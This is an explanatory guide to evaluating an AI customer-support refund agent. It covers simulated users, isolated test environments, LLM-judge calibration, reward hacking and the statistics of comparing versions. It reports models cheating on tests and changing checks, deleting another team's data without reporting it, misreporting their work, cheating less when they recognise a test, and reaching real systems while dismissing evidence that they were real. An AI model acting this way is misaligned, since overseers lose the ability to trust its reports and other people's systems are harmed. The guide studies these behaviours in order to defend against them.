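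Lyft's first simulated users were too pleasant. Ung says the team used a leading general-purpose model, which patiently explained its problem in long, complete messages, and the support agent passed more than 90% of the tests. Lyft's real users were impatient, often already frustrated, and unwilling to explain much. The team then fine-tuned a model on real users' messages so that it would write like them. The agent's scores fell, although Ung doesn't say by how much or how large the test set was. DeVries, reporting on another talk by Ung, adds that the agent had performed poorly in production after scoring 90% in simulation, and that the gap between simulation and production narrowed with the new simulated users.

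Experiments with human participants support Lyft's explanation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, and compared them with 31 simulated users talking to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% of people's messages. The participants were following a script for a study. Customers who have really lost money may be even less patient, so the true gap could be wider.

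Simulated users can make a test harder as well as easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks that they had sorted by difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed in all five trials with a simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On one group of moderately difficult tasks, its success rate dropped from 60% with the simulated user to 39% with Americans. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them, since the agent failed some of them five times by chance, but this can't explain the drop on the moderately difficult tasks.

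The gap also varied with the customer's dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated user predicted the second group's results less accurately. A shop that tests with one simulated customer may therefore overlook the customers its agent serves worst.

Even the choice of model to play the customer affects the agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent fixed and tried seven models as the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. One opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

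This fault barely changed the pass rate, so a team that looks only at scores won't notice it. But in successful conversations with customers who volunteered too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. If Dana's first message includes the order number, the shop can't find out whether its agent would have looked it up. Jain and Sandhu used one language model both to write the rules for judging the simulated customers and to apply them, so their exact fault rates deserve some caution. The range in the agent's scores doesn't depend on that judge.

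In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two reviewers with customer-service expertise checked 194 simulated conversations and found only four in which the simulated user made an error that could have prevented a capable agent from succeeding. That count doesn't cover over-helpful customers, who make a task easier, so both findings can be true.

Several partial remedies exist. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which presents a framework for testing voice agents, describes a check that detects conversations the simulated user has spoiled, for example by withholding necessary information or repeating a request that the agent has already fulfilled. A team that uses such a check should apply it to successes as well as failures. If it reviews only the failures, it will remove those the simulated user caused but keep successes that also resulted from the simulated user's mistakes, which will inflate the score.

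Giving the simulated user better instructions is another remedy, but it was not enough in a small experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of a model's habits more human, yet the model's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Fine-tuning can also fail: four models that developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation gave the agent lower success rates than people did, apparently because they followed their role-playing instructions badly. Lyft's lower scores therefore don't prove that its simulated users are realistic. The reported narrowing of the gap with production is better evidence, though it is second-hand.

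Simulated users can still be good enough to compare two versions of an agent. DoorDash cut its chatbot's hallucinations by 90% in simulation and reports that the improvement carried over to live conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could reasonably start by having a few support staff play customers for an afternoon.

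### A clean environment for every trial

The environment can distort a score as much as the customer can. A fresh database for each trial keeps out leftover data from earlier ones, but Anthropic points out that trials sharing a limited resource, such as memory, can still all fail for the same reason. Ten failures caused by one overloaded machine may look like strong evidence against the agent.

The environment also needs stand-ins for the systems the agent acts on. Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes how Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, gives each tool a real version and a mock version that returns a fixed or locally generated result. Larson's team copied the approach and found it useful but unreliable. Results were informative when every test passed or every test failed, but most runs were mixed. Larson blames much of this on carelessly written prompts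 and mock results.

Mocks that return fixed results are a particular problem when an agent changes data. Suppose the refund agent refunds $64 and then looks up the order to check. A mock that always returns the original record will show no refund, so a careful agent may reasonably pay a second time. The shop needs a working copy of its database in which a refund appears in every later lookup. *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the bank Nubank, which tests changes with simulated customers and consistent mock data before trying them on real customers.

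Dates are easy to overlook. If the test database stores a fixed delivery date for the cracked kettle, the order will pass the 30-day limit about three weeks later, and an agent that correctly refuses the refund will fail the test. The harness should recalculate the date for each trial or set the environment's clock to match.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

A test copy protects the shop only if the agent can't reach anything else. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases from that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration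 had left the connection open.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers three of the four incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed, so reading a small sample of transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

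The July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The models' conduct and their isolation were separate safeguards, and both failed in these tests, though Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

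Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default in security tests and to verify the block before every evaluation. It also asks them to monitor runs as they happen and stop any that go out of bounds. Limits should be phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. Finally, Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because an agent that can't complete a task often looks for another way. The shop can confirm this with reference solutions, which gives it a second reason to write them.

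A refund agent is much less likely to break into anyone's systems, but the shop could make a similar configuration mistake. If somebody copies the live payment key into the test environment, a night of trials could send thousands of real refunds. If the test mailbox forwards its messages, real customers could receive emails about orders they never placed. The shop should use credentials that work only in the test environment and block all outside connections except the one to the model. Before each evaluation, the harness can try to reach the payment provider, the live database and an ordinary website from inside the environment. If any attempt succeeds, the harness should stop before the first trial.

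## Grading the agent's work and checking the graders

Anthropic recommends grading an agent's work with code where possible, with an LLM judge where code can't do it, and with human experts sparingly, mostly to check the judge. Any grader can be wrong, so a team has to test its graders before relying on their scores.

### Choosing a grader for each requirement

It is usually best to start with code that inspects the outcome, for example by counting the refunds for the cracked kettle. Such a check costs little to run and gives the same result every time, and a developer can easily see why it failed. But it accepts only what its author anticipated. If it looks for the exact text "$64.00" in the confirmation email, it will fail an agent that wrote "$64".

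Code can also check the agent's tool calls and their parameters. Anthropic's sample refund task requires the agent to call tools for verifying identity, issuing the refund and sending confirmation, and it limits the refund call to $100. If the shop applied that limit to each call separately, an agent could pass by splitting a larger refund across several calls, so the check should add up all the refunds on an order.

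Static analysis checks code, without running it, for problems such as type errors or known security weaknesses. In another of Anthropic's examples, a coding agent has to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. Tests confirm that the page now rejects one, and static analysis can find new weaknesses that the tests don't cover. The shop doesn't need static analysis because its refund agent writes no code.

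An LLM judge reads a transcript and applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. It can handle any wording, but it costs more than code and may give different verdicts on the same transcript. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and allowing the answer "Unknown", so that a judge without enough evidence doesn't make something up. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, adds that the judge should point to the passage or tool call behind its verdict, so that a person can check the verdict without rereading the whole conversation.

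The criteria should leave the judge little to interpret. For example, "the closing message states the amount that the shop refunded" has a definite answer, unlike "the agent handled the refund well." To check the amount, the judge needs the refund record as well as the messages, so the harness should show it both.

Human experts are slow and expensive, but they set the standard for the judge. The shop's support managers can label the transcripts used to test it, decide unclear cases and occasionally read a sample of its verdicts.

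### When to grade the path

Anthropic has found it too rigid to fail agents for departing from a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. Suppose the kettle task required the agent to verify the customer, look up the policy, issue the refund and send the email, in that order. An agent that looked up the policy first would fail even though the customer got the right refund. A new model that works slightly differently might fail dozens of tasks this way, and developers could waste days trying to correct valid behavior.

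Some steps matter whatever the outcome, though. An agent that pays before verifying the customer's identity has broken a rule even if the customer turns out to be genuine, because next time it may pay a stranger. A reasonable test is whether skipping the step would be wrong even when everything ended well. The shop can then check that step alone and let the agent choose how to do the rest.

The path also helps explain a result. Arize points out that an agent may pass after issuing risky commands or retrying until it gets lucky, while another may plan correctly but fail because an outside service timed out. The harness should record timeouts separately from bad decisions, since developers fix them in different places.

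Here is a full set of graders for the kettle task. The rows on policy and tone add requirements to the original task and resemble criteria in Anthropic's sample.

| Requirement | Grader | Passes when |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Code, reading the database | The order has exactly one refund, for $64 |
| Other orders | Code, comparing the database before and after | No other order has changed |
| Email | Code, reading the test mailbox | The mailbox holds one message, to this customer, with the amount $64 in any usual format |
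| Identity | Code, reading the transcript | The agent successfully verified the owner of the order before its first call to the refund tool |
| Length | Code, reading the transcript | The conversation took no more than ten turns |
| Closing message | LLM judge, with the refund record | The message describes the refund correctly and promises nothing further |
| Policy | LLM judge, with the policy text | Everything the agent told the customer about refunds agrees with the policy |
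| Tone | LLM judge | The agent acknowledged the customer's trouble and was polite |

The shop should require every check except tone to pass, and report tone separately. Anthropic also describes weighted scoring, in which the combined score has to reach a threshold. That works for qualities that can reasonably offset each other, but here it could let a warm apology make up for a missing identity check.

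### Testing a judge against people

Suppose the support managers label 200 transcripts, 150 as good and 50 as bad. The judge then grades the same transcripts without seeing the labels.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it good | 141 | 9 | 150 |
| People call it bad | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The judge agrees with the managers on 176 of the 200 transcripts, or 88%. A judge that passed everything would reach 75%, because three-quarters of the transcripts are good. Looking at the two rows separately is more useful. The judge passes 94% of the good work, which is its sensitivity, and fails 70% of the bad work, which is its specificity. The shop wants the judge mainly to find bad work, and the judge misses 30% of that work.

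The shop should next read the 24 transcripts on which the judge and the managers disagree. Arize's guide notes that such cases often expose a fault in the specification: the judge lacks some context, the rubric omits a preference, or the reviewers never agreed on what success means. The shop might find that many of the 15 bad transcripts the judge passed involve a refund tool error that was missing from the judge's input. After fixing this, it should test the judge again on newly labelled transcripts, because a rubric tuned on the first 200 will tend to perform better on those than on others.

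The shop should also record the judge's model, instructions, rubric and output format as one version. If it replaces the judge's model, scores may rise or fall even though the agent hasn't changed, so it has to compare the judge's scores with people's again.

A judge's quality depends heavily on the task. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a benchmark by Tan and colleagues in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%. Their errors may also be systematic, since features such as a response's length or style can affect the verdict.

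An average can therefore hide a group of conversations that the judge grades badly. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that uses human labels to reduce such biases, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from those labels. The shop's agent might serve speakers of some dialects worse than others, as Seshadri and colleagues found with a simulated retail agent. If the 200 transcripts contain few such customers, the shop won't know whether its judge detects the worse service.

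### Correcting the judge's score

Even an imperfect judge can give a usable estimate if the team knows how often it errs. The judge passes some good conversations and some bad ones, so its overall pass rate is

judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

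If the judge passes 60% of a new batch of conversations, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.64, or about 47%. In a batch of 1,000 conversations, that means about 469 are good. The judge passes 441 of those and 159 of the 531 bad ones, which makes 600.

With this judge, an agent that failed every conversation would score 30%, and a perfect agent would score 94%. The raw score is too high when the true success rate is below about 83% and too low when it is above that. It also understates differences, so a real improvement of 10 points would appear as 6.4.

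In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They tried it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and it reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied.

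The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so the labellers must agree or have a way to settle disagreements. It also assumes that the judge does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, and that the judge's error rates are the same on the new conversations as on the labelled ones. The formula still works if the share of good conversations changes, which Lee and colleagues see as its main advantage over some other corrections.

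The error rates are estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the labels and the new conversations. If the shop's 60% comes from 1,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 33% to 57%. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity from only 50 bad transcripts.

Lee and colleagues also show a better way to split the labelling between bad and good transcripts. Under their rule, the shop would label roughly 120 bad transcripts and 80 good ones for this judge, which would cut the margin from about 12 points either way to 9. The shop must find the extra bad transcripts without looking at the judge's verdicts, because searching among those the judge had failed would lead it to overestimate how much bad work the judge catches.

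More simply, the managers could label 200 random conversations from the new batch and ignore the judge, and the margin would be about 7 points. Using the judge makes this one estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark. A judge can still flag individual conversations for review, and calibrating it becomes more worthwhile if the shop can reuse the same labels for many later batches.

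### Comparing two versions with the same judge

Reusing labels is risky when the agent changes, because the judge may miss a larger share of one version's mistakes than the other's. Suppose a new version of the refund agent is no better than the old one but writes more polished messages, and the judge now catches only 50% of its bad work instead of 70%. The raw score rises from 60% to 71%. If the shop corrects both scores with the old error rates, the false improvement grows from 11 points to 17.

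Fiedler found errors of this kind with real models. In one test, two LLM judges graded answers that two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to biology questions from a public benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. One judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Every value in both estimates' confidence intervals had Gemma behind.

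The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measured the judge's quality on each model with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The shop's judge has a *J* of 0.64. The correction divides by *J*, so it magnifies any mismatch, especially when the judge is poor.

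Labelling some answers from each model helped. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which adjusts a model's average human label using the judge's scores on the unlabelled answers. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points, roughly three times the true gap. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the PPI++ estimate was close to the true gap, while the shared correction again wrongly put Qwen ahead.

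These were exam questions and fairly small models, so the errors may not be the same size for a support agent. But with modest effort, the shop can follow Fiedler's advice by labeling some transcripts from each version, reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for both, and making a weaker claim if these differ much between the versions. To measure small gaps between versions, it may have to rely on human labels or the code checks.

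### Graders that were wrong

Code graders also need checking. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact results impossible to reproduce. After Anthropic fixed the faults and moved the model to a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of each change separately, so the grader may account for only part of the 53-point gain.

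How to fix a grader depends on the task. A grader for research results should accept reasonable rounding, but a grader for refunds should reject a refund of $63.90 for a $64 kettle.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a subtler fault in its benchmark for measuring how long a task agents can complete. Anthropic reports that several tasks asked the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required it to exceed that score. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, failed, while models that ignored the stated target did better. Such a fault can reverse a ranking as well as lower a score. The shop could easily make the same mistake by testing for refunds "under $100" when its rule allows exactly $100.

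Sometimes the grading code works as intended but the expected answer is too narrow, as in the τ²-bench task where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The team then has to change either the task or the policy.

Faults can also inflate an agent's score. Buleandra tested a new model as a data analyst, and it appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points. Buleandra read the transcripts before passing the result on to Anthropic's researchers. The new model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned by adding LIMIT clauses, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

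Buleandra's case shows why people should look for faults in a test when the score is good, just as carefully as they naturally do when it is disappointing. Anthropic says it doesn't take scores at face value until somebody has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts.

### Agents that pass without doing the work

An agent may also exploit a weakness in the grader, satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. A coding agent might change the tests instead of fixing the program. If the shop gave its support agent a tool for closing tickets and counted every closed ticket as a success, the agent could score well by closing tickets without helping anyone.

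Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and describes the method.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
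|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that measured only free space would have passed this run. The shop's check that no other order has changed protects against a similar problem.

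The small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model could be level with Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Neither statistical uncertainty nor a conflict of interest could explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

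A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the instructions described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one deliberately obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if they hold more widely, a model may cheat more in real use than a recognisable test suggests.

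Cheating can account for a large part of a benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. All but one of the models cheated. They searched the internet for published solutions, read answer files in the test infrastructure and probed the environment for clues.

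Kouremetis notes that NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The figures aren't directly comparable, since 0.3% is a share of all logs and Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes. NIST also warns that its transcript-search tool may miss cases.

Hacking exercises reward agents for getting around obstacles, so these rates probably overstate how often a support agent would do the same. The evidence from outside tests is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from people whose agents misbehaved. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified and can't show how common the behaviour is, but they suggest it also happens outside benchmarks.

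### Making cheating harder

Telling the agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the infrastructure.

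Asking an agent how it did a task is no substitute for checking its work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A stronger defence is to keep the checks where the agent can't read or change them, and run them after the trial. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Hidden checks can still be fair if the agent is given every rule it has to follow, such as refunding only damaged items. It doesn't need to see the expected refund amount or the query that checks it.

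The checks should also examine evidence that the agent can't create just by claiming success. A row in the payment provider's test system is better evidence than a ticket marked "resolved", and comparing the whole database will catch damage that a single query would miss. If the answer to a task exists on the internet or in a leftover file, the team has to block the agent's access to it. NIST calls the use of such material solution contamination.

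Old attempts can do harm even when they contain no correct answer. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A team that stores past failures in its agent's memory as warnings might therefore teach the agent to cheat. Starting each trial in a fresh environment avoids this.

Some cheating will get past these defences, so people still have to read transcripts, especially those of surprising successes. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case it reported. But skimming transcripts can mislead. When a grader flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts and suspected a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer reading showed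 that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it claimed to have used.

A team can also plant a loophole and record whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable loopholes to a public set of command-line tasks, so code can identify cheating without a person or an LLM judge. The shop could put a note in the test database containing a staff code that skips the identity check, and tell the agent that only staff may use the code. A trial fails if the agent enters the code, even if the customer is genuine and the refund is correct.

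## Telling a real change from random variation

Suppose the shop rewrites its agent's instructions and reruns its 100 tasks. The old version passed 90 and the new one passes 86. Even with perfect graders, this doesn't show that the new instructions are worse, because an unchanged agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The shop first has to know how much its score varies by chance.

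### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Both equal the ordinary success rate when *k* is 1, but as *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, together with τ-bench.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimates are

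pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. Suppose the refund agent handles the cracked kettle correctly in 8 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, and this shortcut comes out too high on average.

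A suite's pass^k is the average of its tasks' pass^k values. Take two tasks with success rates of 100% and 50%. Their pass^3 values are 100% and 12.5%, so the suite's pass^3 is 56%. Cubing the average success rate of 75% would give 42%, which is right only if the agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task. Three agents with the same average can therefore differ a great deal:

| Success rates on four tasks | Average | pass^3 | pass@3 |
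|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 75% | 56% | 94% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last agent is probably the easiest to repair, because its developers know exactly which task to work on.

pass@k suits a product that can try several times and recognise a success, such as a coding agent that writes five patches and keeps one that passes the tests. pass^k suits an agent whose every attempt counts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of tool calls, points out that an agent connected to systems it can change gets no free retries. The shop's agent can't issue three refunds and keep the best one.

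Each customer still gets only one attempt, so the ordinary success rate is the better estimate of how many customers the agent serves well. pass^k shows how reliably the agent handles the same problem when several customers bring it. The choice of *k* is somewhat arbitrary, and a large *k* gives almost any agent a very low score. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has a pass^3 of 94% and a pass^100 of 13%. The shop should pick one small value and keep using it.

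### How consistent current models and agents are

A high score on a single try can hide a lot of inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, and the paper estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each version four times. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

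Some of this drop is expected because small error rates compound. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

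GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied from one try to the next. It answered a question correctly 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% on four tries in a row. Its score for whole groups fell to 92.4% almost entirely because it always failed certain versions of a question. Repeating one version would not reveal this weakness, so the shop should also word the kettle request in several ways.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, gave the models no tools, and found that 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A support agent's figures could be quite different.

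In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times on each task from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, and from a corrected part of τ-bench. Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency of outcomes was low for every model. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task, so an agent that passes four of five trials scores only 0.36.

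Other benchmarks from 2026 suggest that the strongest models now perform fairly consistently on some kinds of work. In *APIFlow-Bench*, 19 models attempted 467 tasks five times each. The leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five trials had to succeed, while gpt-5.4-mini's fell by 26.3. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 58.3% and succeeded every time on 46.9% of the tasks, so most of its successes came on tasks it passed every time. It ranked fifth on average success and second on consistency. Kimi-K3 was much less consistent, succeeding at least once on 93.9% of the tasks but every time on only 17.6%.

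Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Part of the disagreement may come from their measure of consistency, which gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task every time, whereas pass^k gives it zero.

A team that switches to a cheaper model may lose consistency before it loses ability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared how well agents found the causes of software faults with a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol. The share of cases that the agents solved at least once in three passes was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share they solved in some passes and not in others was about a third with Luna and 7% or 8% with Sol.

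### The margin of error on a score

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the true rate by chance. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, with one trial each, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a 90% score on 100 tasks is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the shop's 90% has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The new version's 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two versions had taken separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.0² + 3.5²), or 4.6 points. The four-point fall would then have a margin of error of ±9 points, which is compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 5. The result doesn't prove that the new instructions are either harmful or safe. Mistakes by an LLM judge would add more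 error.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from all the tasks that somebody could have written. The standard error then covers chance in both which tasks ended up in the suite and how the agent performed on them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. If the shop wants to know whether the agent got worse at these 100 tasks, only prediction noise matters. If it wants to know about refund requests in general, both matter, and the formula isn't enough, because the shop deliberately chose tasks that its agent had failed.

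The usual formula is also unreliable for small suites and for scores near 100%. An agent that passes all 20 of its tasks has a calculated standard error of zero, which would mean the shop could be certain that the agent never fails. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software includes, or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The problem matters most for regression suites, where a perfect score is normal.

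### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Both versions of the shop's agent attempted the same 100 tasks, so the developers can compare them task by task with the exact McNemar test. Tasks that both versions passed, or both failed, give no evidence about which is better, so the test ignores them. Suppose six tasks newly fail and two newly pass. If the versions were equally good, each of these eight tasks would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The probability that eight tosses split 6–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 74 in 256. This gives a p-value of 0.29, far above the customary threshold of 0.05.

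| Newly failing | Newly passing | Score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 90% to 86% | 0.13 |
| 6 | 2 | 90% to 86% | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% to 82% | 0.02 |
| 12 | 4 | 90% to 82% | 0.08 |

The same fall in the score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many tasks changed in the other direction. With fewer than six changed tasks, the p-value can't drop below 0.05. In the example where nine tasks got worse and one got better, treating the scores as two separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.10, missing a difference that pairing the tasks reveals. Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both versions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in the median comparison of two models, a paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

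A low p-value can occur by chance. If the shop tests 20 harmless changes at the 0.05 threshold, it should expect up to one false alarm on average. *NeutronGym* (2026), which reports more than a dozen tests, treats only p-values below 0.001 as confirmation. It also gives the number of tasks that changed in each direction, as the shop easily could, so that readers can see how few cases a result may rest on.

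Developers should also read the transcripts of the tasks whose results changed. If all six new failures come from the agent misreading the same new sentence in its instructions, that is evidence of a real fault, and it outweighs the non-significant p-value of 0.29.

The test also doesn't measure how much the result would change if the shop ran everything again. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, three runs of one agent on the same cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A team that compared one run of this agent with one run of a rival could easily pick the wrong agent.

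### Repeated trials are not extra tasks

Teams can run each task several times, but ten trials of 20 tasks don't provide the same information as one trial of 200 tasks. Suppose an agent passes 15 tasks in all ten trials and fails the other five in all ten, for a score of 75%. Treating these as 200 independent results would give a margin of error of ±6 points. But every trial gave the same result as the first, so the repeats added no information about how the agent would do on other tasks. The margin should be calculated from 20 observations, which makes it about ±19 points.

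Results that belong together in this way form a cluster. The simplest correct method is to average the trials of each task first, then calculate the standard error from those averages:

standard error = standard deviation of the task averages / √(number of tasks).

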